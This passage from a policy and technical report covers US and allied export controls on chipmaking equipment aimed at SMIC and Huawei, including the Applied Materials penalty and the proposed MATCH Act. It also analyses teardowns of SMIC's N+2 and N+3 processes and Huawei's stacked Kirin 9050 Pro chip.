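BIS said in September 2023 that it was looking into the "purported" 7 nm chip, according to the South China Morning Post. The House members thought SMIC had probably broken US law, because American technology is used throughout the chip supply chain.

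The May 2020 rule on Huawei determines whether SMIC needed a licence to make the Kirin 9000S. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, and SMIC almost certainly knew who its customer was, so it needed a licence if it used the kinds of US equipment that the rule covers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later published good evidence on this point in a case against the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) states that SMIC bought 180 tools from the company between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. SMIC installed all of them in its Chinese factories, and many were still running in 2026. The order doesn't identify which machines processed Huawei's wafers. But CSIS reported an estimate that Chinese toolmakers could supply fewer than 10% of the types of advanced equipment in a 7 nm factory, so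 SMIC very likely used American machines to make the chip.

BIS's 2020 rule on Huawei has no node threshold, so SMIC would have needed a licence to make even a much older kind of chip for HiSilicon. It could also have broken that rule using machines it had bought legally. A violation would therefore show that BIS had failed to enforce the 2020 rule, not that SMIC had got around the 2022 rule on factories.

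Even with proof, BIS had limited means of punishing SMIC. The company was already on the Entity List, and its factories and executives were in China. BIS could refuse more licences, but American suppliers would then lose sales to SMIC's older factories. The South China Morning Post reported that by March 2024 the administration was considering sanctions on a network of companies it suspected of making chips for Huawei, and on firms that might buy restricted equipment for it.

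### The overlay rule of October 2023

BIS published its revised rules on 17 October 2023. For lithography, it followed the June 2023 Dutch rules, which combined a more realistic resolution formula with a limit on overlay, but BIS set a stricter overlay limit.

Overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner aligns successive exposures, distinguishes immersion scanners better than resolution does, because ASML's models all print equally fine lines in one exposure. BIS set its overlay limit at 2.4 nm rather than the Dutch 1.5 nm, which brought two older groups of machines under its controls.

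Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group, compared the two limits:

| ASML scanner | Released | Overlay | Within the Dutch limit of 1.5 nm? | Within the US limit of 2.4 nm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2013 | 2.5 nm | No | No |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | 2.0 nm | No | Yes |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 nm | No | Yes |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 nm | Yes | Yes |
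| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.0 nm | Yes | Yes |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9 nm | Yes | Yes |

The NXT:1980 series was the most important addition. *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as the machine that TSMC, Intel and SMIC used for their 7 nm-class processes.

ASML builds these scanners in the Netherlands, so BIS also had to extend its jurisdiction. It lowered the minimum American content for these scanners from 25% to zero, so a single American part was enough to bring a scanner under US controls. It exempted countries that had equivalent controls of their own. ASML could not easily avoid the rule by removing the American content, because its subsidiary Cymer makes lasers for its DUV scanners in San Diego. Patel and colleagues estimated that redesigning the NXT:1980 without US technology would take many years.

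However, the BIS rule required a US licence for machines with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm only if the buyer would use them to develop or produce advanced chips. Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC could still receive the NXT:1980 at every site except SN1 and SN2, the Shanghai factories where it made 7 nm chips. They considered this much too lenient, because a determined buyer could move the machines.

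The overlay rule therefore corrected the error in the original lithography formula but kept the end-use test, so ASML and its customers still had to establish what each factory was making. Goujon and Kleinhans expected this to be a heavy burden at sites that made both older and advanced chips. Managers at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, told investors that customers probably misused tools less often than people feared, and that Lam followed strict guidelines.

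ASML said the rule would affect "a handful of fabs" and block 10% to 15% of its expected shipments to China. China accounted for 46% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter of 2023, so the blocked sales would have been about 5% to 7% of its total revenue that quarter.

### What BIS had planned before the phone

The new rules came seven weeks after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, but BIS had planned most of the changes to the equipment controls before the phone's release. It had issued the October 2022 rule as an interim measure that it would revise. Patel and colleagues found that most of the new equipment controls matched those that Japan and the Netherlands had announced in the spring and early summer of 2023. Some copied translations of the Japanese rules word for word.

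The stricter overlay limit also seems to predate the phone. Reuters reported on 29 June 2023 that the US government was preparing to go further than the Dutch by restricting foreign equipment with even a small amount of American content at about half a dozen Chinese factories, including one that belonged to SMIC. The MinerVa mining chip had already shown in 2022 that SMIC could make 7 nm chips without EUV.

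According to Fuller, Raimondo promised at her 19 September hearing that the coming revision would address concerns about the phone. The phone may have made it harder for BIS to delay or weaken the rule, but there is little sign that it changed the rule's design. It more clearly influenced the pressure from Congress and later action against SMIC's advanced plant.

### What the October 2023 rule left open

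Fuller thought the revision loosened the controls on almost everything except lithography. BIS had narrowed the technical descriptions of controlled equipment after companies complained that they were too broad. He considered this the wrong response because officials had been approving licences generously even under the broader descriptions.

He identified several other gaps:

- Chinese research factories could still buy equipment. US officials had little control over machines once they were in China, so a buyer could move them to a production line.
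- BIS exempted companies from other countries with operations in China from the restriction on U.S. persons.
- Some controls now covered equipment "designed for" an advanced node instead of equipment "capable of" working there. BIS took this wording from Japan, whose exports stayed strong after its own controls began in July 2023.
- The equipment list covered parts only if they were for machines on the list.

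One of Fuller's industry sources called the result a "hot mess".

Patel and colleagues were less critical of the equipment list, which covered more kinds of etching machine than before. But some additions had little to do with SMIC's 7 nm process. One covered wet etching tools that remove silicon-germanium much faster than silicon. Chipmakers need them for gate-all-around transistors, the design that follows the FinFET.

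Analysts disagreed about how far the lithography controls could push SMIC back. Fuller thought strict enforcement would eventually push it back to 14 nm, and expected ASML and Nikon to keep selling the NXT:1980 and similar machines, but with software that prevented customers from using them for 7 nm chips. Goujon and Kleinhans thought SMIC could build up high-volume production of 7 nm phone chips with DUV machines if it could get spare parts and servicing. They thought the rule would mainly make it slower and more expensive for China to make large AI chips.

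They also expected critics of the 16/14 nm threshold to argue that any chipmaker can reach it with DUV machines, so controls set there will never stop all production. A limit at 5 nm and gate-all-around transistors, they would say, is much closer to the point where chipmakers need EUV. Such a limit would have left the Kirin 9000S outside the controls.

### Sales of equipment after the October 2023 rule

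Equipment sales to China rose sharply in 2023. Patel and colleagues found that the combined Chinese revenue of ASML, Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron grew from $3.7 billion in the first quarter to $5.1 billion in the second. They put the third quarter at $8.7 billion, compared with a previous record of $5.8 billion, but that figure is partly an estimate because two of the companies had not yet reported their results.

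ASML said it had filled Chinese orders because other customers were postponing theirs, and denied that Chinese buyers were rushing to buy before new restrictions took effect. Patel and colleagues called this explanation "convenient". Both causes probably contributed, since demand outside China was weak and Chinese buyers knew that Dutch controls were coming.

After the rule took effect, ASML's sales to China rose from about €7 billion in 2023 to about €10 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. Most of the machines it sold there went to factories that make older chips, which the rule was not meant to affect. The totals show that SMIC's other sites and other Chinese chipmakers could keep buying, but not whether the rule kept scanners out of SN1 and SN2.

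By December 2026, Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The decline from 46% is weak evidence that the controls worked, because the earlier figure came from an exceptional quarter. The share also depends on how much ASML sells elsewhere, and the boom in AI chips has raised demand for its EUV machines.

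### Licences and letters in 2024

Governments next targeted shipments that their published rules still allowed. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, two of its most advanced immersion scanners. The revocation closed part of a gap in the 2023 Dutch controls, which let ASML complete deliveries until the end of that year, but it came very late. ASML said the decision affected only a few Chinese customers and would not materially change its 2023 results.

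The US government concentrated on SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs the advanced Shanghai factories. Reuters reported in February 2024 that the Commerce Department had written to American suppliers in late 2023 to suspend their permission to sell to SMIC South. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, which let it act much faster than if it had changed its regulations.

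The letters addressed the supply of materials and parts, which SMIC needs continuously, unlike scanners. They were the most direct response to the phone, but the plant has no public sales figures that would show their effect. Production evidently continued, and Sankar estimates that the yield had risen by 2025.

In May 2024, a few weeks after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, the Commerce Department revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei. Intel told investors that its revenue for the quarter would be below the midpoint of its forecast range. Qualcomm had already said that it expected no chip revenue from Huawei after 2024, because Huawei was using its own 5G chips. The revocation affected sales but did not limit SMIC's production and, if anything, gave Huawei another reason to order from SMIC.

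In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own licence for exports of ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML had needed a US licence to send these machines to advanced Chinese factories since autumn 2023. Because BIS exempted countries with equivalent controls, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead. The change had more to do with a disagreement over who should control Dutch exports than with limiting what SMIC could buy. ASML said it expected no effect on its financial outlook.

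Spare parts remained a problem. The South China Morning Post reported that in early 2024 American officials were pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls and trying to get Germany and South Korea to join them. One aim was to stop parts from reaching China through those countries.

### Treating one SMIC factory differently from the next

BIS still treated SMIC's advanced plant much more strictly than its other factories. McCaul objected to this in another letter to Estevez in 2024, which appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce’s BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*. He wrote that BIS could refuse to license an item for SMIC South but approve the same item for a neighbouring SMIC factory. A "wafer bridge" connected the two buildings, so SMIC could easily move wafers between them.

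BIS treated each building as a separate facility to protect ordinary chip production. With a bridge between buildings, SMIC could benefit from this policy without moving any machines, by sending wafers to the next building for some steps and bringing them back. McCaul did not present evidence that SMIC was doing this.

He also doubted that anyone could check, arguing that Chinese law allows the government to order companies to hand over goods and restricts the inquiries a foreign supplier can make. He asked BIS to inspect all of SMIC's factories and suspend its licences if China refused.

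The 7 nm chips are strong evidence that SMIC broke the rule on Huawei, but not that it diverted equipment. McCaul called them a "smoking gun", arguing that SMIC South should not have had the American tools it needed if buyers had obeyed their licence terms. But SMIC had bought much of its equipment legally before October 2022, and foreign companies had continued to supply it.

### The factory measures of December 2024

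BIS issued its second large revision on 2 December 2024. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Many were Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, and others were chip factories with suspected links to Huawei. BIS also imposed further restrictions on SMIC.

Two new foreign direct product rules covered equipment made outside the United States, one for certain types of equipment bound for China and the other for sales to selected companies on the Entity List. Both applied to machines from South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, where SMIC had obtained American-designed equipment and parts. Rubio and McCaul had requested a rule of this kind for SMIC before the October 2022 rule, and House members had requested one in September 2023.

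BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. This avoided a dispute with the two governments whose companies mattered most, but it let Dutch and Japanese engineers keep servicing machines at SMIC's advanced factories, which Americans had not been allowed to do since October 2022.

BIS also issued new guidance to address the problem of connected buildings, telling exporters to treat a physical link to an advanced factory, such as a bridge, as a warning sign that they had to resolve before shipping.

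Applied Materials told investors in February 2025 that new export restrictions would cost it about $400 million in revenue that financial year. This is clearer evidence of an effect than there is for the earlier measures, though the expected loss was less than 2% of the company's annual revenue and covered all its Chinese customers, not just SMIC.

### The Applied Materials case

The largest penalty connected with SMIC was against an American supplier, Applied Materials, which agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC without a licence. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

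Before the restrictions, Applied Materials built most of each implanter in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. In spring 2020 its trade staff began to plan a different route, in case the US government restricted sales to SMIC. They called it "dual-build", as the Bureau of Industry and Security order explains:

1. The Gloucester plant partly assembled the main modules after SMIC placed an order.
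2. It shipped them to the company's South Korean subsidiary, together with all the remaining parts.
3. The subsidiary and a local contractor finished and tested the modules.
4. The subsidiary sent them to SMIC in China, where they were joined to an enclosure and a wafer-handling unit shipped from Singapore.

On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials by letter that it needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company applied for licences to ship from Gloucester but also sped up the Korean route because it feared losing the business to foreign competitors.

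BIS counted 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempted ones, worth about $126 million in total. It treated the modules as American goods even after the work in South Korea, so they still needed a licence. SMIC South received implanters, but so did other SMIC subsidiaries with factories in Beijing, Tianjin and Shenzhen.

The case partly answers an earlier question about how SMIC got American equipment. Some industry sources had told CSIS that only third parties, not American companies, were to blame for diversion. In this case, the manufacturer itself sent whole machines, although it didn't deceive anyone about the buyer. The charges concern the missing licences.

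Applied Materials' illegal shipments to SMIC explain only a small part of SMIC's 7 nm production. They were worth about 9% of what SMIC had bought from Applied Materials in the five years to 2020. The shipments ended before October 2022, so Applied Materials broke the 2020 Entity List rules, not the factory controls. According to Fuller, the criminal investigation began in October 2022, almost a year before the phone appeared.

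Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods, and the second largest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ever imposed, according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company must also carry out audits, and the staff and executives responsible have left. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* explains that BIS can bar the company from exporting if it breaks the agreement within three years. Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action, according to Particle News' *Applied Materials to pay $252.5 million to settle US export-control case*.

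The fine was about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue, and it came more than three years after the last shipment. It may discourage other suppliers from rerouting goods, but it could not affect what SMIC had already installed.

### The trade truce

BIS revised its chip controls every year from 2022 to 2024. The revisions stopped under President Trump, and BIS had made no substantive update since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's 2026 newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

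In September 2025 BIS tried to close one gap that mattered for SMIC, issuing a rule that automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Exporters would have needed a licence to supply the subsidiaries that SMIC was suspected of using to buy parts, although a company that hid its ownership could still have escaped notice.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce on 30 October 2025. The US government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on. The rule had been in force for only weeks, too briefly for sales data to show any effect.

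The truce made export controls part of a wider negotiation. Senate Democrats pressed Trump about his dealings with Xi when the two met again in September 2026, Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Its lead sponsor in the Senate is Pete Ricketts, a Republican. The bill would set minimum controls in law, taking away much of the Commerce Department's discretion (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the bill is meant to address Chinese companies' use of subsidiaries and front companies, and allied companies' freedom to sell and service equipment that American companies cannot.

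The table compares the existing rules with U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | Existing rules | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | Licence depends on overlay and, for some models, on the factory | Ban on exports of all models to China, except to existing foreign-owned factories |
| SMIC's factories | Strictest treatment for advanced factories | The same strict treatment for all of them |
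| Dutch and Japanese servicing at advanced Chinese factories | Allowed | Licence required, which the government would refuse |
| Foreign equipment with American content | Zero minimum in some cases | Zero minimum for all equipment covered |

The bill would also cover every factory that belongs to Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, including their affiliates and joint ventures. Suppliers would no longer have to find out which node a SMIC factory was using or which building would use a machine. This would remove the main weakness of the October 2022 rule, but it would also cut off much ordinary chip production that BIS had chosen not to restrict.

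The bill has a separate test for adding other kinds of equipment. A type of machine qualifies if China cannot make enough to meet 75% of demand in China and the other countries of concern, or if Chinese versions are clearly worse than the market leader's. American officials would have to list these machines within 60 days of the bill becoming law. They would also have to start urging allied governments at once to adopt matching controls. If an ally had not done so after 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on that country's equipment. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

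ChinaTalk expects the limits on servicing to matter most. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full time to adjust machines and replace parts, and some experts think the tools would stop working within a year without this servicing. Estevez predicted in 2024 that SMIC's process would degrade, and continued servicing helps explain why it did not.

Production probably would not stop so quickly. Most of these engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors, so the factories could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply light sources for the scanners, and that unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts. The scanners themselves would be the hardest to replace.

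The proposed MATCH Act would cost ASML considerably more than earlier controls. JPMorgan estimates that it would reduce the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The lost revenue would equal about half of what ASML currently earns in China.

The Dutch government objects to the principle as well as the cost. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said European controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). His claim doesn't rebut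 the sponsors' complaint about servicing, because European companies can do that work legally.

ChinaTalk compares the bill with the Reagan administration's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. Allies have had much longer to prepare this time because American officials have been negotiating with them over chip equipment for years.

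The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the MATCH Act, and its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass by the end of 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, IO+ reported on 8 December. If it does wait, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, because a new Congress begins in January.

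## 2024 to 2026: what SMIC and Huawei made next

SMIC made Huawei's next two flagship phone processors on N+2, the process it had used for the Kirin 9000S. It moved to a denser process, N+3, in late 2025. N+3 fits about 5% more transistors into a square millimetre than N6, a TSMC process from 2020, but nearly a fifth fewer than TSMC's 5 nm process. In September 2026 Huawei began selling a phone processor made of two stacked dies, a design that raises density without finer printing.

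### Two more phone chips on N+2

Huawei put the Kirin 9010 into its Pura 70 phones in April 2024. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* identifies the process as N+2 "with high confidence". The chip was probably a revision of the Kirin 9000S. iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions* found the same model number on both packages, with only the last digit of the revision code changed, and an expert told iFixit that a new chip usually gets a new number.

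The Mate 70, released in November 2024, had been rumoured to have a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9100. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* found a Kirin 9020 instead, again made on N+2. A Reuters story carried by 106.5 The Buzz reported that the 9020's die was 15% larger than the 9010's, and that a lack of better lithography machines had limited SMIC's progress on performance and yield.

| Processor | First phones | Launch | SMIC process | Die area |
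|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro | August 2023 | N+2 | 107 mm² |
| Kirin 9010 | Pura 70 series | April 2024 | N+2 | About 120 mm² |
| Kirin 9020 | Mate 70 series | November 2024 | N+2 | About 140 mm² |
| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80 series | November 2025 | N+3 | About 140 mm² |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate XT 2 | September 2026 | N+3 and N+2 (unconfirmed) | Two dies of 121 mm² |

Because the process stayed the same, Huawei could add transistors only by making the die bigger. Sankar of TD Cowen estimated that N+2's yield had improved. Huawei's use of a bigger die is modest evidence for this, because a bigger die costs more and is more likely to have a defect.

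### What N+3 is

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on a new process, N+3, which was still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2, according to Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025). Some outlets put N+3 in the 5 nm class based on the same analysis, including Design & Reuse in *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025).

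STEEL Team and colleagues published the dimensions in June 2026, which support TechInsights. They cut slices through a Kirin 9030 and a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. N6 is a later version of TSMC's 7 nm process and uses EUV for some layers. The table gives the pitches they measured and, for some N6 layers, the standard values they used instead. They identified the patterning method for the fins and the three lowest wiring layers. The methods for the gates and M3 follow from their pitches.

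| Layer | N+3 pitch | Method in N+3 | Pitch the scanner prints | N6 pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 32 nm | SAQP | 128 nm | 34 nm |
| Gates | 57 nm | Double patterning | 114 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | SAQP | 130 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 | 38 nm | SADP | 76 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | SADP | 80 nm | 40 nm |
| M3 | 44 nm | Double patterning | 88 nm | 40 nm |

The biggest change from N+2 is in M0, the lowest wiring layer, whose pitch fell by 19%, from 40 nm to 32.5 nm. Double patterning cannot go below about 38 nm, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning for wires as well as fins. The slices show signs of this in the finest wires, which alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width and have trenches that narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. M1, at 38 nm, is now at the limit of double patterning.

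N+3's standard cells are 228 nm high, against 240 nm for the densest cells in N6. The usual density formula, a weighted average of a NAND gate and a flip-flop, gives:

0.6 × 4 / (3 × 57 × 228) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × 57 × 228) ≈ 0.0001134 per square nanometre

SMIC's newer process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, 22% more than N+2 and about 5% more than TSMC's N6, which fits 107.7 million. The lead over N6 comes entirely from SMIC's shorter cells (228 nm high, compared with 240 nm), since both processes have the same gate pitch and the same single break between cells.

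SMIC shortened the cells partly by moving the gate contact, which connects each gate vertically to the wires above. In N6, this contact lands beside the active part of the transistor, over insulation, and takes up some of the cell's height. In N+3, it lands directly on top of the transistor. The tighter M0 wires also helped, because five of them fit between a cell's power lines, compared with four in N+2 and N6.

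Memory improved by a similar amount, with SRAM taking up about 19% less area than in N+2. But N+2's memory cells were unusually large, so part of this gain only brings SMIC level with other 7 nm-class processes.

N+3's M0 pitch is also smaller than the 36 nm that Intel uses in Panther Lake, a processor made on its 18A process. But N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, according to STEEL Team and colleagues. Intel moved the power wires to the back of the chip, so it doesn't need such a tight M0 layer on the front. The pitch comparison spread widely and was distorted into a claim about density. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly reports that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10% higher transistor density than Intel's chip.

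Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC reached N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. It didn't list the machines, and SMIC had been able to buy Dutch and Japanese equipment until well into 2023.

### Why the density did not bring efficiency

The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier and is further behind in efficiency. Its largest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's current low-power core is 20% faster on integer tests at 1 watt, so it does about 5.4 times as much work for the same energy (1.2 × 4.5).

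This figure exaggerates the weakness of SMIC's process. Apple's core is made on a much newer TSMC process, so the comparison does not test N+3 against N6. The cores also run under different conditions. A chip's power rises roughly with its clock frequency and the square of its voltage, and higher frequencies need higher voltages, so a large core running near its top speed always looks inefficient next to a small one running slowly.

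Apple's M1 chip of 2020, made on TSMC's 5 nm process, allows a better comparison because its large core also draws about 4.5 watts. That core is 57% faster than Huawei's prime core. STEEL Team and colleagues found that it does 35% more work in each clock cycle, which leaves a clock speed advantage of about 16% (1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16). Work per cycle depends mostly on the core's design, while clock speed depends more on the manufacturing process. The effects of design and process are hard to separate completely, since a denser process gives designers room for wider cores and larger caches.

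N+3 may still be less efficient than its density suggests. The density formula counts transistors but ignores how much current they carry. Where speed matters most, designers using N6 choose a second, larger cell with three fins per transistor, which switches faster. STEEL Team and colleagues found only cells with two fins per transistor in the Kirin 9030. Narrower wires also have higher resistance, which slows signals.

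Progress over the Kirin 9020 was uneven. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient on integer tests. The medium cores did 17% more work per cycle, but their power use rose faster than their speed, so their integer efficiency fell by 7%. Neither type could hold its rated top frequency. The graphics processor was 70% to 79% faster, mainly because Huawei used the smaller transistors to fit six compute units instead of four.

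### N+3 and the forecasts of a 5 nm chip

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2023 that SMIC would make a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived roughly when they expected but falls short of that density. Schleich and Reinsch had said SMIC could not go below 7 nm. N+3 is still in the 7 nm class, though it is clearly better than the process they had in mind.

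STEEL Team and colleagues worked out what a 5 nm-class successor, which they call N+4, would need. SMIC has not announced such a process. Cells 198 nm high and a gate pitch of 54 nm would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm. The pitch of the M2 wiring layer would have to shrink to about 35 nm, and that of M1 to 36 nm if SMIC keeps its current layout. Both layers would then need quadruple patterning, which N+3 uses for only one wiring layer. The team considers each step plausible but expects the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the move from N+2 to N+3.

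### What N+3 costs and how well it yields

The only figures in circulation for the cost and yield of SMIC's 5 nm process are unreliable. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relays a Wccftech report that SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and that their yield was a third of TSMC's. The article appeared in March 2025, eight months before anyone could buy an N+3 chip. Its figures are nearly identical to those the Financial Times had published a year earlier, so they may be the same claims repeated. The report also said that Huawei would use the 5 nm process for its Ascend 910C AI chip, but that chip belongs to a series that SMIC makes on N+2.

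TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes the Kirin 9030 as a production-quality phone chip but predicts low yields for much larger chips, because DUV lithography has limits and the process is new. It gives no figure for those yields.

IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that Huawei used the Kirin 9030 in the standard version of the Mate 90, launched in October 2026. This is some evidence that the supply of N+3 chips was growing, since Huawei would probably have kept scarce chips for its most expensive models. Growing supply doesn't show that the yield is high, because SMIC could also have processed more wafers.

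### LogicFolding: stacking two dies

Huawei's next chip gained density in another way. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, by Huawei's head of semiconductors, Tingbo He (2026), proposes that chipmakers focus on reducing the time signals take to travel rather than on shrinking transistors. The method for doing this in phone chips is called LogicFolding.

In an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one plane, and signals between distant blocks travel through long wires. Long wires have more resistance and capacitance, so signals take longer to arrive and need extra circuits, called buffers, to boost them. With LogicFolding, Huawei divides a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face through copper pads 1.5 micrometres apart. A signal can then go straight up to the other die instead of across the chip. Tingbo He reports that this shortened the wires in one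 test core by about 30% and halved the number of clock buffers.

The first product was the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei announced on 7 September 2026 in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. Huawei gives its density as 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. These numbers come from an unusual formula:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

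The formula assumes two transistors in every slot one gate pitch wide and one cell high, and ignores the space that real circuits need for isolation. For N+3, with a measured gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, it gives 2 / (57 × 228), or about 154 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei's 155 million and the teardown's 113.4 million therefore describe the same process, but only the teardown figure can be compared with the usual figures for TSMC.

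The figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre is even less comparable, because Huawei counts the transistors in both stacked dies but the area of only one. Counting the area of both gives 119 million, fewer than in the flat chip. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's method to a stacked AI chip from AMD and got 460 million.

### What teardowns of the Kirin 9050 Pro found

Kurnal Insights, a firm that photographs chips, published the first images on 30 September. According to IT之家, they show two dies that each measure 11.13 by 10.84 mm. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a second analysis by the Chinese video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open. Geekerwan concluded that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the other on N+2. A social-media analyst reached the same conclusion from Kurnal's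 images. Neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed it.

The N+2 die holds mostly cache, along with the circuits that connect the chip to the outside. About 80,000 vertical connections run through it to carry power and signals to both dies, and the space around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area. In the prime core, most of the units that do calculations are in the upper die, with their caches directly below.

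This is less ambitious than the theory. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a second die. Huawei has gone further by spreading each major block over both layers with much denser connections, but most of the logic still seems to be in one plane. Tingbo He calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and says Huawei folded only selected critical paths. Qualcomm will license patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026).

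Huawei claims that at equal performance the new chip cuts power by 66% in the AI processor, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the large processor cores, as Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports. The last figure is plausible. Huawei's test data, summarised by TechSoda, show the voltage falling from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, which by itself would cut power by about a third:

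1 − (0.9 / 1.1)² ≈ 33%

Shorter wires could account for the rest. The graphics figure is harder to interpret because Huawei also doubled the number of compute units. Twice as many units can do the same work at a lower speed and voltage, which saves power with or without stacking.

Huawei's comparisons of whole phones reflect several changes at once. The Mate XT 2 is 42% faster overall than its predecessor, according to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), but the predecessor had a Kirin 9020, so the gain includes the move from N+2 to N+3. IT之家 reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimates the new chip narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple in phone processors from about four years to three, but says heat and yield are still problems.

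Yield is a concern because both dies have to work. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda, says that Huawei bonds whole wafers together and cuts them up afterwards. The dies are the same size, which fits this account. A factory that bonds whole wafers cannot test the dies first and pair only the good ones, so the combined yield is the product of the two dies' yields. The table uses the Poisson model and assumes the same defect density for both dies.

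| Defects per cm² | Yield of a flat 140 mm² chip | Yield of two bonded 121 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |

Spare memory cells would reduce the real loss, because they often let a cache work despite a defect. Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, as one would expect if the chip were costly or scarce.

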